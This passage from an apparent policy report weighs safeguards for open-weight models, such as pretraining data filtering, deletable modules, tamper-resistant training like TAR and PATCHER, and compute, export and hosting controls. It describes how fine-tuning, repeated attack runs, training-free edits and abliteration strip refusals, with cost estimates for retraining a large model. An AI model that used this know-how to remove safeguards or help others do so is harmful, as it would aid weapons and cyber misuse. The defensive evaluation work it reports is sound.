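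Getting the data to fine-tune hazardous knowledge back into a model might be an obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and estimate that a good fine-tuning set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time. They concede that nobody knows how the set's quality affects the attack. Their own attack used the same documents that had supplied the filter's word list, so it was a demanding test in that respect.

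### Other studies of filtering

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). It compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, then trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data had been filtered. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic reports this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

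This is weak support for a release decision. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so it had little knowledge to lose, and Chen and colleagues did not try to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning. Their most useful finding is that the detector that did best on artificial test documents slightly worsened the results when they added it as a second stage to the real filter. A developer therefore cannot cite a classifier's accuracy as proof that the filter worked, and has to test the trained model.

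Later work filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. By this measure, both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models.

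It is less clear how long the ignorance lasts under fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo document filtering as to undo a leading unlearning method, whereas *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering had a tenfold advantage over circuit breaking. For token filtering, Rathi and Radford's ratio was 13. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also removed medicine from the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps added one that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. For a model of about a billion parameters, the added steps raised the fine-tuning needed for recovery twentyfold, but only to about two million tokens.

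| Study | Model and missing material | What counts as recovery | Fine-tuning after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters; hazardous biology | Correct answers to questions | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million; biology in Wikipedia | Predicting biology text as well as an unfiltered model | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion; medicine | Predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens, or 2.09 million with the added step |
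| Maiwald and colleagues | Up to 3 billion; viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model | Under $80 of computing |

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) obtained its figures as a comparison for a different method, described below. The results for text models differ by a factor of more than 1,000, probably in part because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer questions. The size of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models also matters. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had read only about 20 billion tokens, so the filtered one had less medicine to catch up on. Neither explanation accounts for the whole range, and a developer cannot assume that a resistance figure measured on someone else's model applies to its own.

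The protein study matters most for practice, because specialised biology models usually come with open weights and their developers already rely on filtering. Researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at the rest, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance took less computation for pathogens of special concern than for the large group of bacterial and unclassified viruses. The computation needed rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models. But protein sequences are mostly public, so finding the data takes almost no effort, whereas the argument for filtering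 language models' training data rests mainly on that data being hard to find.

### Modules that stay behind at release

A developer may want to offer a model with dangerous knowledge to vetted customers and a version without it to everyone else. Producing both by filtering the training data takes two training runs. To avoid the second run, researchers have tried to confine knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small set of the model's weights, which the developer can delete before publishing the rest.

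Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of each layer's weights for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being on that subject could change only the reserved weights, and the software switched those weights off for text labelled safe. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The method's main advantage is that it tolerates bad labels. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled hazardous text tends to change them too. In the Wikipedia experiment, relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after unlearning. The method made general training 6% less efficient.

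In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a model with a shared core and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the model trained on a virology paper, the virology module always changed, while the core changed only about half the time. On ordinary text, the core mostly ran without the modules so that it would not come to depend on them. One training run produced versions of the model that would have taken five runs with data filtering. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

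With half the labels missing, the modules did considerably better than filtering. Roland and colleagues score removal by the fraction of its normal training an ordinary model would need to predict the forbidden text as well as the tested model does, so lower is better. The modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered one 0.85. Even at 0.60, the model keeps a good deal of its ability to predict the forbidden text, though much of that is probably general command of language.

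They suggest deleting dangerous modules before an open release. The evidence that this works is still limited, because their attacker fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than the attacker in *Deep Ignorance*. They also don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would weaken the separation.

### What filtering misses

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Anyone who downloads a model can connect it to a search engine or a folder of papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the document can read it without a model, so the model adds limited help. That argument is fair for a single passage but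 less convincing when the help consists of reconciling 40 papers or working out why an experiment failed, which is where a novice most needs an expert.

Filters also miss some hazardous documents and remove harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. In a corpus with 100,000 hazardous documents, the filter would delete 98,000 of them along with about 125,000 harmless ones, and would leave 2,000 in place. Whether those 2,000 are enough to teach a model a dangerous skill depends on how efficiently it learns. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from fragments quoted in English pages. They worry that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, which would reverse the favourable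 trend with model size.

A classifier also flags documents about a subject, which may not be the ones that teach the skill. Casper and colleagues ask whether unsafe abilities could emerge from text that a filter was right to approve, and find no theory that can predict this. They also report that OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss was ineffective, and that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

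"Filtering" can mean very different things in technical reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety filtering that covers sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Such filtering is no evidence that safeguards against weapons misuse are sufficient.

Filtering has been less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at removing knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) designed a 1.7-billion-parameter model to be harmless. They filtered 600 billion tokens with a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples, and rewrote harmful pages as about 100 billion tokens of educational material. They also added dialogues in which an assistant declines requests, and tagged harmful text so that software could steer the finished model away from it. The attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%,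 but the model refused some requests needlessly.

When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered ones were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, and a handful of examples in the prompt could get around their training. This is probably because being rude or complying with harmful requests takes no precise knowledge, so there is no specific material to filter out. A developer can cite *Safety Pretraining* as evidence of how the model behaves when released, but it would not support a claim that the model resists tampering.

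### Hacking and programming

Dangerous biology is closely related to useful biology, but filtering has separated the two fairly well. *DETER* reports that filtering alone raised the error measure by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions, but by only 0.03 on general questions. Many developers would accept these increases.

Filtering training data is much less certain to work for hacking, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. The Chinese developer Moonshot has already tried it, removing cyberattack material when it trained the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone looking for a security flaw reads code, works out what its author assumed, and finds an input that breaks the assumption. A programmer fixing a bug does much the same. Deleting attack manuals and write-ups of past break-ins would therefore remove vocabulary and known tricks from what a model learns,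 but not its ability to read code.

Results from earlier models support the same conclusion. In simulated networks, gpt-oss lacked general competence, which every developer is trying to improve. GLM 5.3 built its Firefox attacks from published fixes it received at run time, so filtering its training data could not have kept out the crucial information.

Roland and colleagues come closest to a counterexample, since they isolated cybersecurity in a module and separated Lisp from other programming languages. But their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted such papers. A model can predict papers poorly and still be able to break into a server. They accept that it may be impossible to separate two skills that overlap heavily.

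Casper and colleagues also conclude from the work so far that filtering lasts better when it removes a whole field rather than a narrow topic. For hacking, the whole field would be programming, which few developers would give up. This picture could change if a model's scores on realistic break-ins stayed low after malicious fine-tuning, with tools and documents available, while its scores on ordinary software work held up, but none of these studies reports such a model.

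### The claim that filtering can support

A developer who has filtered carefully can claim that, in a named field, the model stays below the danger threshold even after fine-tuning on a stated amount of the best relevant text available. That text should include the documents the developer removed, since they are the most convenient approximation of what an attacker would want. Maiwald and colleagues trained on the removed material, which OpenAI did not do with gpt-oss, and learned how little it took to undo the safeguard. If the model stays below the threshold only when it has no access to reference documents, the developer has to state that condition in the claim.

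Removing hazardous material from the training data can support the argument only for harms that depend on precise, specialist knowledge that is hard to assemble from public sources. Parts of biological weapons work fit this description, and chemical and nuclear weapons may too, though the evidence is thinner. Viral protein design does not fit while the sequences are public, and restricting outsiders' access to hazardous datasets would strengthen the argument. Cyberattacks do not fit on present evidence, and neither do harms that require only a model that does not refuse, such as harassment or fraud.

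The claim covers ordinary users and skilled developers who can strip refusals but have no specialist data. It holds against a professional team only if collecting the data would cost more than the team would plausibly spend. It gives no assurance against a state laboratory with its own records. In the equation for delay, c is the time before the model becomes useful to the attacker. Filtering increases c from minutes to however long the data takes to gather, but only until one team posts its retrained weights.

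## Training safeguards to survive modification

Data filtering has to happen before the main training run, and it protects only against harms that need specialist knowledge. A developer who already has a finished model, or who wants its refusals to last, can try tamper-resistant training, which is extra training meant to make an attacker's later fine-tuning either fail or ruin the model. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and outside testers have generally found much less resistance than the inventors reported.

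### A contest between two training runs

Ordinary safety training adjusts a model until it behaves well as released. Tamper-resistant training adjusts it until it would still behave well after somebody else had trained it again. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) sets out the developer's problem in a form that simplifies to

choose θ to minimise H(A(θ)), subject to U(θ) ≥ u

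Here θ is the set of weights the developer publishes, and A(θ) is the set an attacker gets by fine-tuning them on harmful examples. H is the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model fulfils. U measures how well the published model does ordinary tasks, and u is the lowest score the developer will accept. Without that minimum, random weights would be a trivial solution, because they give a model that is harmless but also useless.

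The problem has two levels because A(θ) is itself the result of a training run. The attacker starts from the weights the developer chose and trains the model to comply. The developer must choose those weights first, without knowing the attacker's data, methods or budget, and can only prepare by simulating attacks.

The best-known method that does this is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced. It replaces the strict condition on usefulness with a penalty:

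minimise λ₁ × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

- attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, which the software draws at random from a prepared set, and E is the average over those attacks.
- L_TR is a penalty that is low when the attacked model is still safe.
- L_retain is a penalty that is low when the model, before any attack, still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to what it was.
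- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much ability the developer will give up for resistance.

Training starts from a model that already has a conventional safeguard. In each of 750 cycles, the software copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the current weights to make that outcome less likely. Calculating exactly how an attack's result depends on the starting weights may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attacker's change to the weights as fixed when it calculates the adjustment.

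The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction errors large, it learned to make them very large for the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding the attacked model for being maximally uncertain about the next word worked better, and eventually held the simulated attacker back for the whole run.

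### From self-destructing models to TAR

The idea of simulating the attacker in this way goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They observed that Meta's first Llama model had leaked online although Meta gave access only to approved applicants, and concluded that developers should assume that weights will eventually get out. The weights themselves should then be the last layer of defence. Their target was economic: fine-tuning the model for a harmful task should be no easier than starting from nothing. For an attacker with n examples, they measured

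advantage = best score from the released model − best score from random weights

with the same search for good training settings on both sides. A perfectly self-destructing model has an advantage of zero or less on the harmful task and keeps its advantage on everything else.

The researchers tested this on a very small language model, using professional biographies with gender-neutral pronouns. The model had to stay good at identifying a person's profession but become hard to adapt to identifying gender, which stood in for a government's attempt to single out a minority. Attackers tried 50 combinations of settings and still did only about as well as they would have starting from random weights. An older method that removed the information without simulating an attack had no effect. Training against simulated attacks of 16 steps was enough, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000.

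The result was promising, but the experiment covered only one task and one tiny model. The developer also had to name the harmful task in advance and collect data for it. Henderson and colleagues warned that people might trust the mechanism too much.

*Representation Noising* (2024) applied the idea to a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Its method, RepNoise, tries to erase harmful information from the model's internal activity. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the training aims to make the model worse at predicting harmful text, keep its general ability, and push its internal activity on harmful text towards random noise. After an attacker had fine-tuned the model on up to 10,000 harmful examples, it reportedly still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions.

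Unlearning has a similar goal but is not designed to account for an attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, with TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and on general questions about other subjects.

| Defence | General questions, before attack | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after 26 attacks |
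|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

All three defences looked successful before the attacks. Afterwards, the unlearned models had regained most of what they had lost, and only TAR still scored near the level of guessing. But TAR lowered the score on general questions by 12.6 points, and the average drop across biology, chemistry and hacking was 10.6 points.

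TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A developer could therefore cite TAR's results as evidence about missing knowledge, but hardly as evidence that refusals will survive tampering.

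### How a test can make a safeguard look durable

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The team included Henderson, who had led the work on self-destructing models. They tested the inventors' published models using only the kinds of attack that the inventors claimed the safeguards could withstand, so any failure would count against the original claim.

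The original test of RepNoise had no random element. Qi and colleagues added randomness and repeated each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range they obtained, so they were not misreported. But an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, and in two of the three settings the most successful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks on biosecurity knowledge. The original study had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. In the new runs, the best attempt with each attack exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the original model.

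Other small changes had large effects. The attacks became more reliable when the team replaced the inventors' training software with a widely used package. An early version of the TAR model scored no better than guessing on the standard test, but above 45% when the testers asked the same questions in a different format and read its full answers. A later version no longer had that weakness, but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

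Averaging results across attacks can also hide a failure. The version of the TAR study that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and reported an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of the 28 were variants of one approach on one dataset. The most effective approach, which largely defeated the safeguard in the inventors' own tests, accounted for only two of the 28, so it had little effect on the average. The revised study cites the critique and claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

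Qi and colleagues also doubt that either method removes knowledge. As with circuit breaking, fine-tuning on unrelated material largely restored what the model had supposedly lost. The methods seem to have obstructed only the attacker's particular way of training the model, and another attacker may train it differently. This objection is more serious than a poor score, because it means that even a good score on these tests would be little evidence of resistance to other attacks.

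The two case studies fit a wider pattern. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Methods that resist fine-tuning for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### Standardised tests in 2026

*TamperBench* applies the same nine attacks to every model. For each model and attack, software tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack could seem to succeed by producing a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help anyone. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and whether its answers are specific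 and convincing.

Across 21 models, including five with added defences, the worst attack on each model scored above 0.74. On undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst attack scored between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack the protected model scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the original. Some of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested form, but most came from wrong answers.

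The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models. Four left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others damaged the Llama models, cutting their general knowledge scores to below 0.10, but harmfulness still averaged at least 0.70. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two.

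Results were better against weaker attacks. When the attack lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of its data was harmful, a tuned version of the Booster defence cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor TAR kept any model's harmfulness below 0.82.

*TamperBench* tests whether models refuse, so its results don't directly apply to models that lack the knowledge to answer, like those in *Deep Ignorance*. It is also limited mostly to models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In preliminary tests of two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, harmful fine-tuning worked at least as well as it had on smaller models from the same families, so there is no sign yet that size alone protects a model.

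All the defences so far prepare for an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Someone with the weights can also attack without training, by interfering with the model as it runs or making a simple edit to it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and a newer method meant to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's general ability. Attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, safeguard and test. An additional defence they propose reduced success rates by 10% to 20%.

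*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an evaluation presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reached the same conclusion with three other models, including one from the *Safety Pretraining* project and one with a self-destructing safeguard. Attacks of this kind substantially increased harmful responses. The study calls for tests that cover prompts, internal activity and weights before release.

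These results do not refute the original claims for TAR, whose threat model expressly excluded jailbreaks. They do weaken any argument that relies on TAR to show that safeguards are sufficient. If the knowledge is still in the model and an attacker can reach it more easily without fine-tuning, then the time fine-tuning would take is no longer a measure of how hard the knowledge is to obtain.

**Longer simulated attacks.** A defence called PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, addresses one likely cause of failure: the simulated attacks are too short. TAR has to run new ones for every adjustment, which makes long ones expensive. PATCHER runs one long attack, records the total change it made to the weights, and trains the model to stay safe under that change for many adjustments before running another. The paper supports this with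 a limit on the error in the developer's estimate of which way to adjust the weights:

error ≤ η × [M₁ × T_real + M₂ × G × (T_real − T_sim)] + smaller terms

T_real and T_sim are the numbers of steps in the real and the simulated attack, η is the size of each step, and M₁, M₂ and G are constants that describe the shape of the problem. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the second term, but the first term grows with the length of the real attack, even when the simulation matches it exactly. The attacker chooses T_real and can therefore weaken the guarantee by running a longer attack.

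PATCHER's headline results are reductions in attack success of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three tests, relative to the next-best method, ordinary fine-tuning on safe examples. These figures come from one of three attack datasets. With the least favourable dataset, success on one test fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Across all combinations of test and dataset, between 16% and 71% of attacks still succeeded against a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This is progress for the field, but too little for a developer who needs harmful help to be rare. TAR came last in every comparison, behind even ordinary fine-tuning, although it had come first in its inventors' tests. Published rankings of defences are therefore likely to change with the model and the attack.

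### What partial resistance is worth

The debate is about whether a safeguard in the weights is worth having if it eventually breaks, since nobody involved claims that one can be unbreakable. Henderson and colleagues argue that every barrier to misuse is imperfect, but that each still makes misuse require more computing power, data or talent. As a result, they argue, some people will give up and others will make mistakes that expose them. In his talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (2025), Stephen Casper of MIT went further and suggested that robustness to tampering might be one of the highest priorities for research on safeguards.

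The reply is that only the first attacker has to do the work of removing the safeguards, since others can download the modified copy. Attacks that don't require training the model make this worse by reducing the skill even the first attacker needs.

That reply is right about safeguards against ordinary harmful requests on a popular model, because somebody will almost certainly share such a copy. If the model remains useful to attackers for two years, and resistance means the first stripped copy appears after two weeks instead of one day, the developer has gained 13 days of protection out of 730. The same two weeks would matter more if attackers kept their results to themselves, as a state laboratory or a secretive group might, because each would have to repeat the work. But such groups also have the most resources for it.

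Safeguards that resist modification are most useful against accidental damage. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service records doesn't want to remove the model's safeguards and won't look for ways around them. Yet *TamperBench* found that harmless fine-tuning also makes models more willing to give harmful answers. One defence reduced the average harmfulness after such training from 0.35 to 0.26, but had almost no effect against deliberate attacks. Qi and colleagues regard protection against accidental damage as useful progress, provided the developer says this is what the safeguard offers.

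Resistance to modification can also raise the cost of an attack only so far. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker will not spend a large fraction of the cost of the original training run, because for that much money the attacker could train an unprotected model instead. As training gets cheaper, that limit falls, and so does the cost of breaking a given safeguard. If the price of computing halved every year, a safeguard that cost $40,000 to break at release would cost $5,000 to break three years later, even if nobody had found a better attack.

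Qi and colleagues suggest a model for honest claims in the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It makes no promise about other tools or a longer attempt. The corresponding claim for a model would be

H(a(θ, b)) ≤ h for every attack a in the list A and every budget b ≤ B

The claim is that no attack of a named kind costing up to B made the model more harmful than h. For example, a developer might say that an independent team tried six named kinds of attack, including some that involved no training, spent up to $20,000 on each, and never got the harmfulness score above 0.2 without losing a tenth of the model's general ability. The strongest claim that testing can support is a minimum cost for named attacks, up to the tested budget.

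Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. H has to be the worst result over repeated runs, since an average would hide the attack that worked. The developer should also report the model's ordinary ability with the safeguard in place, because few people will use a safe model that has lost more than half its score on general knowledge. *TamperTest*, a framework presented at a 2026 workshop, measures safety throughout the fine-tuning run instead of only at the start and end. The resulting curve shows whether protection was holding steady at the tested budget or about to fail.

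The budget B has to include the attacker's search for settings that work. If a run costs $50 and an attacker needs 40 tries, the first success costs $2,000. Anyone who learns the settings can repeat it for $50. In the equation for delay, B is therefore a lower limit on what the first attacker pays for c, and has little bearing on what later attackers pay.

None of the defences in *TamperBench* would support a useful claim of this form against the benchmark's full-strength attacks. Booster's result on one model would support a narrow claim about brief training on slightly contaminated data. For now, a developer can reasonably add tamper-resistant training to a release whose safety rests on other evidence, as long as the training does little damage to the model. The developer cannot count on it to stop a skilled attacker.

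### Encryption and hardware locks

Another approach is to keep attackers from accessing the weights at all. A hardware lock ties a model to particular secure chips, which check that they are authorised to run it. Casper and colleagues point out that software companies already use such locks. But locking AI models would require specialised hardware that many users do not have, and somebody would have to build and maintain the infrastructure for a constantly changing set of models. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether hardware locks could help even as a step towards open release, and expect them to be useful only in niche applications. A lock would also have to hold on every device, since weights extracted from one could be shared freely.

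Homomorphic encryption is a way to compute on scrambled data without unscrambling it. A developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt inputs for it. Users would run the model on their own machines but would first have to send each request to the developer, who could refuse to encrypt it. Existing systems are too limited to do this with large models. According to Casper and colleagues, they can handle models with tens of millions of parameters in practice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger.

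Either technique would also remove much of what people want from open weights, because users could no longer run the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues therefore treat both as possible intermediate stages before publication. A developer that used one could keep some of the premises of the argument for a hosted model, but would lose them once it published the weights in ordinary form.

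## Controls on computing power, hosting and hazardous data

Someone who downloads ordinary, unencrypted weights still needs machines to run them. Anyone who cannot remove the model's refusals needs a site that offers a copy without them, and anyone who wants to undo data filtering needs the missing data. Cloud companies, download sites and database owners can therefore hinder attackers even after the developer no longer controls the weights. A developer that wants to count their controls in a sufficiency argument has to know who operates each control, which attackers escape it, and what happens if the operator stops.

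### Running and retraining a very large model

The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, or four bits per parameter. For the model to run at a useful speed, the weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill ten of them. Servers usually hold eight, so a user needs two servers, which leaves about 850 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

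Retraining all the weights takes far more memory. The usual method uses about 16 bytes per parameter because it keeps a precise copy of each weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. The table gives rough estimates and assumes a rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

| Task | Memory | Hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run Kimi K3 as published | 1.4 terabytes plus working space | 16 H200 chips | $48 |
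| Train a small add-on and leave the published weights alone | Somewhat more | About 24 | $72 |
| Retrain all the weights | About 45 terabytes | About 320 | $960 |
| Run Kimi K3 compressed to two bits per parameter | 0.7 terabytes plus working space | 8 | $24 |
| Run a model with 8 billion parameters at four bits | 4 gigabytes plus working space | A good laptop | None |

The amount of arithmetic in a training run is roughly

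operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text. The same attack on Kimi K3 would take at most 5 × 10²¹ operations. If an H200 performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the attack would need about 4,700 chip-hours, or about $14,000. The true figure is probably much lower, because Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

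A professional team could afford these sums. Getting 320 chips to train one model together is harder and takes experienced engineers. Moonshot has made that easier too. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the company also published some of its own software, including code that lets chips share the work of such a model and tools for running AI agents at scale.

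Novices face a real obstacle, but a smaller one than the size of the file suggests. Clymer and colleagues assumed that a novice has less than $30,000. Renting two servers continuously for a month would cost about $35,000, but renting them for 100 hours would cost $4,800. A user could also keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower. If such a machine produced one token a second, it would take a week to generate the 300 answers in the earlier invented example, at 2,000 tokens each.

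Most people who want a model with its refusals deliberately removed choose a small one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) surveyed such models and found that 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits home computers. The need for computing power doesn't limit who can run those models, but they are also much less capable than Kimi K3. A developer who publishes models in several sizes therefore has to make the argument separately for each size. The developer also has to consider distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's answers, because an attacker who needs only one narrow skill may be able to move it into a model that runs on a single machine.

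To rely on computing costs as a barrier to misuse, a developer would need a red team to try to get the model working without its safeguards on a plausible attacker's budget. The team would be allowed to rent chips and use compressed or distilled versions of the model. If it succeeded only with 16 chips, the developer could claim that people who cannot get 16 chips cannot run the largest version. That claim would then depend on the companies that rent out chips.

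### Customer checks and export controls

Cloud companies can check who their customers are before renting them chips ("know your customer"). In the United States, the government can require these checks through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against exporting the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China with case-by-case review. In return, exporters must list the intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, and verify the customer checks at the data centre, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

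A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their parent companies, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles.

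An H200 rates about 15,800 on that scale, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Running Kimi K3 takes about a fiftieth of that amount, and retraining all its weights takes less than half. A Chinese company could do either without reaching the limit, and the rule would not cover a criminal group based in Europe. BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on American chips. It may slow the training of future models, but a developer can't cite it as a safeguard against people who misuse a model that is already public.

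Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models work only at the right chokepoints, and begins with a case about hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. The order had an immediate effect because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. Nobody could have switched off Kimi K3 once people had downloaded it. For a published model, the remaining chokepoints are the chips and the companies that rent out computing power or run the model for others.

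The United States briefly had an export category for model weights. A rule of January 2025 applied it to closed-weight models, as JD Supra reported at the time, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a broad exclusion for published weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the rule of November 2026 formally removed the category. Just Security raises a more basic problem with such controls, which is that they do little about misuse at home. For example, a licence requirement for foreigners does not restrict a domestic extremist.

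Customer checks would be more useful if they covered everyone who rents a large number of chips, whatever their nationality. Even then, they would identify who is renting the machines but not what the machines are doing, and people who own enough hardware would avoid them. A developer could measure the checks' coverage by paying testers to rent 16 chips under false identities and load a well-known model whose safeguards have been removed.

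The average refusal rate in such a test would be misleading, because an attacker needs only one company to say yes. If each of *n* providers independently refuses a suspicious customer with probability *r*, the chance that all of them refuse is

rⁿ

If 20 providers each independently refuse an attacker 95% of the time, the chance that all of them refuse is 36%. An attacker who applied to all 20 would therefore find a willing provider in almost two cases out of three. The checks would work better if providers shared the names of people they had turned away.

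### What hubs and hosts can do

Hugging Face is the largest hub, a website where people share models. It can remove a model, restrict access to it and record who downloads it. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a ban on content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code.

Stripped models are still easy to find there. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, searched for "uncensored" and "abliterated" and counted about 7,000 models that users had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Abliteration means editing a model's internals so that it stops refusing. A search like this counts copies as well as originals and can pick up unrelated models. 10a Labs ran a broader search and found that about 30% of the results were irrelevant. Among the rest, it identified 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies,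 published between January 2024 and early March 2026. These counts are also approximate, because a language model sorted the results and nobody checked them by hand.

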